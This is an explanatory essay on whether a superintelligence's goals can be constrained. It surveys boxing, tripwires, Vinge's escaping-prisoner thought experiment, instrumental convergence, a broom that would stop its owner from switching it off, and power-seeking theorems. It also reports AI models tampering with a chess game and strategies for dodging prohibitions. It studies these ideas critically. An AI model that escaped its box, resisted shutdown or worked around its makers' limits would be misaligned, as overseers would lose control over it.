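# Can the makers of a superintelligence constrain its goals, or would it always outwit them?

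## What does it mean to constrain a superintelligence, and what is the argument that it cannot be done?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, nearly always an AI in current discussion, that fits the standard definition from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no person can beat does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Some writers set the bar higher; *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies the term to AI that surpasses even the combined intelligence of humanity.

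Some experts expect superintelligence soon but disagree about whether anyone could control it. In what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, people lose control of a superintelligence and end up dead or permanently powerless. In the dominance doctrine, its operators keep control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The two camps largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance.

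An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score best on some criterion. A route planner, for example, compares roads and returns the fastest. An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. A program that drives the car, monitors the traffic and changes course is an agent, whereas the route planner stops once it has produced its answer. A narrow system has abilities, goals or both that cover only one kind of task, while a general system can handle many kinds. This definition of "narrow" includes a system with very broad abilities and one small goal, and much of the argument is about whether engineers could build one.

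No AI system in late 2026 is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and in November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. These systems have mastered some domains but fall well short of greatly outperforming humans in virtually all of them, as Bostrom's definition requires. Forecasters still give a substantial probability to superintelligence before 2030.

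### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it wants

Bostrom calls the makers' task the control problem. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of part of his ninth chapter, explains it as a new version of the old problem of getting an employee to carry out an employer's wishes, with the developer as the employer and the AI as the employee. Bostrom thinks observing the AI's behaviour is not enough, because a system with bad aims could behave well while its makers were testing it.

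He divides the possible remedies into capability control and motivation selection. According to *Motivation selection method*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection influences what it wants to do. "Wants" here means whatever criterion the system uses to rank outcomes, and implies nothing about feelings.

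Boxing is the simplest example of capability control. The makers run the system on an isolated computer with only a few narrow channels to the outside, so that it can do little damage whatever its goals are. But a system with no outside contact is useless, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. *Superintelligence 13* lists other methods of capability control. Makers can stunt a system by limiting its intellect or its information, though a strong system may infer a lot from very little. They can set tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary. Or they can arrange incentives, such as rewards that lose value so quickly with delay that a long-term plot is not worth the risk of detection.

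The familiar example of motivation selection is Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, points out that people come to harm all the time, so a powerful robot that took the law literally might put everyone into an artificial coma. A programmer could tighten the definition of "harm" to rule that out, but Danaher, following Bostrom, expects each repair to leave other gaps, much as legislators never foresee every case to which a court will apply their statute. Bostrom's alternatives to writing the rules directly are to give the system modest, local aims (domesticity), to give it a procedure for working out its own standards (indirect normativity), or to raise the intelligence of a being whose motives are already decent, such as a person (augmentation).

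The families can overlap. An oracle, a system whose only final goal is to answer questions correctly, would usually be kept in a box as well. Danaher notes that even this goal is less safe than it sounds, because making sure of an answer could require vast resources.

If a boxed system is looking for a way out, the box has to hold against its attempts, which improve as the system does. A well-chosen goal doesn't have to withstand such attempts, but the makers have to choose it well in the first place. *Superintelligence 13* also raises, and then partly withdraws, a practical objection to capability control, which is that boxing or stunting a system only helps until somebody less careful builds an unrestricted one. The delay may still be worth having, since a restricted system might do much useful work, including work that leads to a more stable situation.

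### How the worry developed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had made most of the argument by 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started his argument from a checkers program that learned from its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He took this to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

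Wiener accepted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they may understand it too late. An off switch is of little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. A driver who sees a wall a second too late will hit it even if the brakes work. An owner who sets a bottle factory to maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

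He concluded that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, giving the example of the clever Greek slave who must often have ended up managing a duller Roman master. He also concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games might win by the scoring rules but lose the country, if those rules left out what the country cared about. A machine could cause these problems by being faster than people, even if it were no more intelligent.

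In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That is a large condition, because he was relying on the makers to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself.

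Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and replied that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He was also answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked at home, with a limited data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. In the time the prisoner did a year's thinking, the jailers would do about half a minute's. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given years, would find a way out.

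This thought experiment proves nothing by itself, and how convincing it is depends on how sure one is that more thinking time always reveals a way to escape. Vinge regarded it as the easy case. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and he expected a qualitatively better mind to be very different, since a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

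He also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He objected that rules strict enough to work would leave the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition between people, in markets and arms races, would favour the dangerous versions. That could be true even if every restricted machine obeyed its rules, so the objection doesn't depend on a machine outwitting its makers.

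Bostrom's 2014 book gave the subject its present vocabulary and added a reason to expect conflict. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A system whose only goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis might therefore convert the Earth into computing hardware. Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement, and in a later talk he said the answer was a superintelligence that would be safe even after it escaped, because it shared human values.

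Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing about these themes well before the book appeared. He staged role-plays in which he played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, through typed conversation alone, to release him. He also coined the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves while being confident of the outcome it will reach. He went a step further than Bostrom by advising makers not to build a system that searches for ways around their precautions, however good they believe those precautions are.

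### The argument in steps

Many writers on AI risk now accept some version of the following argument.

1. A superintelligence would be far more capable than its makers in a rich domain, meaning a setting with too many possible strategies for people to list or check them all.
2. Its makers therefore could not foresee its plans.
3. What they cannot foresee, they cannot reliably block.
4. Its goals would give it reason to get round the limits they set.
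5. So limits imposed from outside will fail sooner or later, and safety depends on getting the goals right.

The first premise has to be limited to rich domains, where the players cannot consider every possibility. In noughts and crosses they can, so a careful child can draw against any opponent. Wiener observed that chess, checkers, war and business had no complete theory of that kind. A superintelligence confined to the noughts-and-crosses board would have no advantage, but it might have one if it could also influence the room around the board.

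Games also give a way to put a number on a difference in skill. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a score from which one can compute the expected result between two players. If the weaker player trails by D points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. With equal ratings D is 0 and E is one half. At a gap of 400 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent, which could mean one win in eleven games or two draws in eleven. At 800 points it gives 1/101, about 1 percent. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the stronger and the weaker player's expected scores by ten, so the weaker side's prospects shrink quickly and never quite reach zero. The formula takes fixed rules and equal starting forces for granted. A chess rating says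 nothing about how well its holder would do at escaping from a locked room, and nobody has a rating for a superintelligence against its overseers.

One objection to the step from the second premise to the third is that a barrier can stop a plan that nobody foresaw. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought that Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that feeds the machine. A power cut defeats any plan that needs the power, however ingenious. Defenders of the argument can answer with Wiener's point that the operators have to know when to act, and can add that a capable system might by then have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to leave the power on. The premise is therefore about reliability, and its force depends on the failure rate people can accept,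 which is very low for a system that could permanently end human control.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts the fourth premise. He thinks people will keep correcting AI systems as they do now, and that it is unclear what an AI would gain by making itself impossible to alter. The standard reply is that an AI that lets its makers replace its goal will probably not achieve the goal it has now.

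The four premises do not show that getting the goals right is possible. The example of the coma-inducing robot suggests that it is hard, and in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". There is also an alternative to relying on goals once boxes have failed. *Superintelligence 13* reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people trust their neighbours because shared institutions keep the peace, not because they are sure their neighbours share their values. He would rather see AI systems bound into those institutions than rely on the content of their goals.

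The main counter-argument is that a system can far surpass people at its task without having any goal beyond that task. Such a system would have no reason to get round its limits. Drexler later developed this argument into a model of advanced AI as a set of specialised services.

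## Can people foresee the plans of a system smarter than themselves?

The usual argument that people could not foresee a superintelligence's plans starts from chess. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could have played at least as well by making those moves themselves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its exact moves.

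*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, states the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one, at least without a machine's help. The principle is named after Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

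A reader of the entry objected that a person could work out Deep Blue's next move by doing all its calculations with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, but it would take far longer than any game allows, and the principle concerns what people can know in time to act on it.

### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves, and they could expect it to steer towards positions that it scored as good for its own side. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's next move and more sure of the result as the program improves.

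Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city unfamiliar to the visitor. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to reach the airport and can find it.

One commenter on the essay found this unremarkable. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can forecast the room's temperature, but nobody can forecast when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The heating responds to these changes to keep the temperature steady. The comparison seems right, but the forecast requires knowing the setting and that the heater is strong enough for the room. People disagree about both what a superintelligence's goal would be and whether it would have the power to reach it.

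People can sometimes tell that a system is competent without knowing its goal. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* imagines people finding a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could work out that it moved energy efficiently, and that something intelligent had designed it, without any idea of what the energy was for.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The same entry contains a thought experiment about two chess players. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. An observer with no idea what Deep Blue will do can sensibly assign 5 percent to each of 20 legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. If the observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Deep Blue will castle, RandomBlue castles 30 percent of the time.

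So in any position, the observer has exactly the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose a program makes a move the observer thought unlikely, such as a queen sacrifice. It looks like a blunder to the observer, but they allow a 2 percent chance that it is the best move for a reason they have missed. If Deep Blue evaluates the position correctly, it will play the sacrifice only if it is the best move, so the observer expects to see it with 2 percent probability. RandomBlue will therefore also play it 2 percent of the time, whether or not it is good.

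If Deep Blue now gives up its queen, the observer should conclude that the sacrifice works and that they are in trouble. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer should still think it is 98 percent likely to be a blunder, and can expect to win sooner.

In Arbital's notation, Deep Blue gives each legal move y an estimated value EU[y], and it plays the move z only if

EU[z] > EU[y] for every other move y.

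So when z appears, the observer can infer that it came out ahead of every alternative, including the move they would have picked. Their favourite may have been worse than it looked. But if they rated z near the bottom, it also had to beat all the other moves, and the most likely explanation is that z is much better than they thought. RandomBlue doesn't compare moves, so the observer learns nothing about a move's value from seeing RandomBlue choose it.

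A reasoner with unlimited computing power could never be in this position, because it could follow every line of play to the end. The rules of chess fix the whole tree of possible games, but no person can see all of it, so a better player's surprising move gives the weaker player information about a part they had not seen.

An overseer watching a capable AI system is in a similar situation. The better the system is at its task, the less an apparent mistake counts as evidence of a real one. But this holds only where the system is competent, and a system that is strong overall can still be weak in places. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading chess program, at 3700, against a human record of 2882. By the Elo formula, the human record holder could expect to score about 1 percent against it. Yet the essay also shows a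 position, with extra pieces for White, where Stockfish's strange verdict is a real error, because people can easily see that the position is a draw.

### Plans that nobody would recognise

People often cannot list the options open to a smarter system the way they can list the legal moves in a chess game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. Superior intelligence is the usual cause, but a program that is less able than people overall can also surprise them if it searches a part of a rich domain that they find hard to explore. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things, so the condition can arise long before superintelligence.

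In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent's plans depend on facts that people do not know. Yudkowsky's example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would understand a proposal to bring water from the river and run it over the surfaces of a room. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation and no working model, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything. Thinking faster would not help them much, because they do not know the physics behind the design, such as the relation between pressure and temperature.

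If people review a system's plans before it carries them out, they may be able to judge a plan they merely failed to think of themselves. But if the plan relies on facts they don't have, they could read every line of it and still approve something disastrous.

How common such plans would be depends on the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain rich when more computing power keeps turning up better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, and neither is a problem with only one good solution and nothing to guide the search for it. Guessing a long random password at a login screen is roughly like the second case, because a guess with one wrong character gets the same refusal as any other, so a cleverer guesser gains very little. Most practical problems are richer than either, and the entry argues that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability.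 It also warns against setting a low ceiling on what such an agent could achieve, comparing this to people in the tenth century trying to estimate the limits of twentieth-century technology.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has presented Vinge's principle as a formal impossibility result. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction.

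1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The second step assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be useful, which excludes a reader working with pencil and paper, who would be too slow. The third step assumes that anyone who makes the same decisions as the system is equally smart, however they arrived at them. But a person who copies Deep Blue's moves from a screen will win many chess games, and few people would call them a great player. The proof therefore has to exclude that kind of help, as Vinge's principle does explicitly.

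Even if those assumptions hold, the proof shows only that a person would fail to predict some of a superintelligence's decisions. It doesn't establish which ones, or how many. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses might be perfectly predictable. An overseer might foresee nearly everything a system does and miss only harmless details, or the one action that matters.

Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict specific actions, and he allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He also proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. In the queen sacrifice, Deep Blue's move raises the observer's belief that the sacrifice works from 2 percent to near certainty, a surprise of log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. The same move from RandomBlue does not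 change that belief, so the surprise is zero.

His paper also lists things that would stay predictable. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Physicists can sometimes forecast the large-scale behaviour of a system whose details they cannot compute. Bostrom has argued that people could infer a good deal about the world after a superintelligence is created from the values of whoever creates it.

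Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. He repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as part of a larger argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Both conclusions require the further premise that safety depends on predicting each action. If every action open to a system were harmless, its makers would not need to know which one it would take.

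### The chess analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the chess comparison central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They likewise expect that as AI systems acting in the world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

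In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports an argument that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, partly because of its speed and partly because it could use undiscovered science to find strategies nobody can currently anticipate. In this argument, the contest would be like a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

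Another of their comparisons is an ice cube in hot water, according to a review of the book on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing. Everyone knows that the ice will melt, even though nobody can trace the path of each molecule. But people are sure about the ice because they have seen a lot of ice melt, and sure about Stockfish because it has a long record of beating people, while no superintelligence has a record.

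According to the chess analogy, people could not foresee the machine's moves but can foresee that it would win. Critics have mostly disputed the second claim. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, points out that both chess players can see the whole board, and that the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals and biologists can't see or calculate that much, and even the smartest of them are regularly surprised by battles and experiments. If the world is that hard to predict, a superintelligence's plans would sometimes go wrong too. That wouldn't help people foresee the plans, but it would make the outcome less certain than that of a game against Stockfish. The review adds that chess players start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.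 How much this matters is partly an empirical question, and chess games played at a handicap provide some evidence.

The same review suggests that a person could avoid losing to a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends, which should give about an even chance. The blog Windows on Theory likewise objects that people facing a dangerous AI would use every tool they had, unlike a chess player. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which applies only to people working without a machine's help. But the principle settles less than it seems to if people have a second system of similar strength and can trust its advice. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people could trust it. According to Kraus, they expect that nobody would know how to steer any of these systems well enough, and that the systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. This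 disagreement is much less about foresight than about whether people can give AI systems the goals they intend.

### Can people block what they cannot predict?

People might be able to block a superintelligence's plans even if nobody can foresee them. In noughts and crosses, which is an easy case, a careful player can always draw, even against a smarter opponent.

A novice can't foresee everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it will only make chess moves, because it searches through chess moves and outputs one of them. The novice will lose the game, but can limit the loss by deciding beforehand how much to bet.

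Some limits on more general systems also work without anyone foreseeing the system's plan, because they take away something that a great many plans would need. Kraus suggests that AI companies could tighten their security so that a system would struggle to steal a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Biology laboratories could do the same, which would make it harder for a system to start a pandemic. An eleventh-century ruler who could never have recognised an air conditioner could still have stopped anyone from building one by denying them metal. But the builder could not have made much else either, and boxing an AI would likewise limit the other things it could do.

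Kraus also proposes that cheap, fast language models could read a system's outputs and messages for signs of malice. This depends more on foresight than the other measures do, because the monitor has to recognise a harmful plan, and a plan that relies on unknown facts might look harmless.

Defenders of the original argument reply that no real computer is a closed domain. Yudkowsky says that a perfect noughts-and-crosses player is limited to a draw only if it cannot, for example, switch its transistors so that they act as a radio, escape onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows that makers who say a system has no way out are making a claim about everything in the physical world that its hardware could affect, and they may not know all of it. A milder case, involving no unknown physics, has already happened. Fortune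 (2025) reported that several AI models, told to win at chess and given command-line access by the testers to enter their moves, tampered with the game instead.

To turn its transistors into a radio, a system would have to connect facts about its own memory chips with facts about phone signals and the internet, and then search for actions that exploit the connection. Stockfish also runs on transistors, but it searches only chess moves. The reply therefore has force for general agents but very little for a program like Stockfish.

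A barrier against a general agent is only as trustworthy as people's knowledge of what the barrier is made of. People understand the chemistry of lead and gold very well but human psychology much less well, and Arbital counts psychology among the rich domains. Yampolskiy quotes the related argument that newly discovered ways of exploiting the human mind have often surprised people, and that people should expect more of them. A boxed system is useful only if somebody reads its answers, so any useful box includes a human reader, whose weaknesses nobody can fully list.

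## Why would a capable system work around the limits placed on it?

A gap in a barrier matters only if a system finds it, either by looking for it or while looking for something else. The chess engine Stockfish will never find one, because it searches only chess moves. Writers who expect a superintelligence to search more widely usually rely on two claims about goals that Bostrom named in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that different final goals tend to lead to the same subgoals.

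### Can a very intelligent system have any goal at all?

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at reaching goals in many kinds of situation. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think arguments about AI risk mix this sense with a broader one. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal was to become much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is simple enough to work with and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

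Armstrong supports this by spelling out what denying it would involve. If no efficient system could have some goal G, then a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build such a system would fail, and so would a designer of unlimited intelligence. The society could not even pursue G effectively itself, since a society that works towards a goal is also a kind of agent. For most goals this is very hard to believe. He also points out that brilliant scientists and mathematicians have ranged from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with letter bombs.

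The thesis is about which agents could exist, not which ones people are likely to build. Armstrong expects developers to aim for a small part of the space of possible goals, so he treats the thesis mainly as a warning to them that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. It doesn't guarantee bad goals either, because if almost any goal is possible, a system could have the goal of answering one question and then stopping. The reason to expect conflict has to come from instrumental convergence.

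### Why different goals might lead to the same subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless designers take special precautions, a goal-driven AI will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. No programmer would have to put these tendencies in, because they would follow from almost any goal.

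*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that looks through the available actions and picks one with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The goal seems modest because nothing can score more than 1, but the broom would keep bringing water even after filling the cauldron. It might put the probability that the cauldron is full at only 99.9 percent, because there might be a leak. If another bucket would raise that to 99.99 percent, fetching it adds 0.0009 to the expected score, and nothing in the program counts against fetching it.

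If Mickey switches the broom off, the chance of a full cauldron falls. A broom capable enough to work this out would give a higher score to actions that stop him. In taking those actions, it would be following its program rather than rebelling against it. Soares thinks designers can avoid this only by deliberately working on the goal itself. This is the problem of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction.

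The philosopher David Thorstad is not convinced that real systems would behave this way. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but denies that agents will therefore seek it, let alone seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors.

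The broom would rob the bank if that helped fill the cauldron, because its score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. Much of the disagreement is about how closely a real superintelligence would resemble the broom.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the convergence thesis. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and each state carries a reward. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

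They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s if it acts optimally, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

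Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state forever, and its reward there averages 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states, or switch between them, will settle in the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With a hundred such states the average rises to 100/101, so the agent has more power simply because it has more states to choose from.

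The theorems also apply to a particular reward function, without any randomness, by shuffling which states get which rewards and counting the results. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in any of three places, one of which is shutdown. If the three rewards differ, shutdown gets the highest one in a third of the shuffles, and the optimal policy avoids it in the rest. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with suitable symmetries, at least as many shuffles favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost stays on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are very different from the game's own score.

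This result covers only environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Their count also weights every shuffle equally, although designers try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

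A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that choose based on the expected utility of outcomes. But according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the theory applies to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward function used in training. A system might learn to pursue something else, which could be better or worse.

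One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then solve the shutdown problem by telling their agents about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are much the same. But this reply gives up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

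I think this is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. It weakens the argument about the broom much less, because that argument doesn't rely on counting states.

### Gallow's weaker tendencies

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a more mixed result using ordinary decision theory. In a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown and could include putting the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that even if Sia's desires are random, rationality makes some choices more likely than others.

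Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages are less often extreme. So when there are several options with random values, a guaranteed outcome is more likely than a gamble to be the best. Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted.

Gallow explains that Sia is somewhat biased towards early actions that open up more choices later, because more plans begin with them, but also somewhat biased against them, because they leave more to chance. He has "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular case. Citing Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might not even keep options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

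These are modest tendencies compared with the ones Omohundro described. But Gallow says a critic could reasonably question how he assigns probabilities to Sia's possible desires. If most of the possible desires concerned the whole course of the future, for instance, control over the world would help with nearly all of them, and gathering resources early would look much more attractive. There is no agreed way to choose these probabilities, and a real system's goals would come from its training rather than a random draw.

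*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires. It argues that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to take the means to it. If this is right, it weakens the standard reply to Kelly, that an AI would resist being given a new goal so that it could achieve its current one. The broom would still resist, though, because its program uses the current scoring rule to rank every action, including letting Mickey rewrite the program.

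### Forbidding one plan at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how forbidding a bad plan could go wrong with an AI whose goal is to maximise human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers catch this in time and add a penalty of 100 points for giving anyone heroin.

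The AI switches to cocaine, so the programmers penalise every drug on the prohibited list. It then considers inventing a new drug that isn't on the list. When they forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do that, and later to pay humans to do it. After the programmers block those plans, it designs an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. They penalise that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage. The fix seems to work until the AI becomes too capable for them to edit and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

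A penalty on one plan does not change the scores of similar plans. Some of these probably score highly for the same reason the forbidden plan did, so the plan the system chooses next is often nearly identical, changed only enough to avoid the penalty.

Arbital gives three conditions for expecting a system to work around its limits. First, the system must search for plans by their consequences, or in some other way that can find a similar plan when one is blocked. Second, the domain must be rich. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical that might work like heroin. Third, the system must lack an exact definition of what its makers value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching how it evaluates positions.

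When a new law forbids something profitable, people often find a similar scheme that just obeys the letter of the law. An early AI program called Eurisko did the same in a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament directors changed the rules to make swapping slower, but according to Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new tactics, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow down the fleet.

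In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with the analysis but doubted that anyone sensible would build such a system. He wrote that maximising some quantity minus a list of ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so people who want something they cannot define will have to build a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. He had in mind agents that choose actions their overseers would approve of. The reply was that such agents would probably also turn out to be maximising something over a rich domain, once the design was worked out in detail. Arbital advises listing the kinds of plan a system may use instead of the ones it may not.

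Armstrong has suggested teaching the system to generalise from its patches. His example is a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. If its makers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and if they forbid that, it breaks a red one. Ideally, the robot would work out from the first few patches that it should not break vases at all. Armstrong hopes that a system with enough varied examples could infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children. But the system might learn the wrong lesson from its corrections and manipulate the people who issue them.

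### Wouldn't it know what its makers meant?

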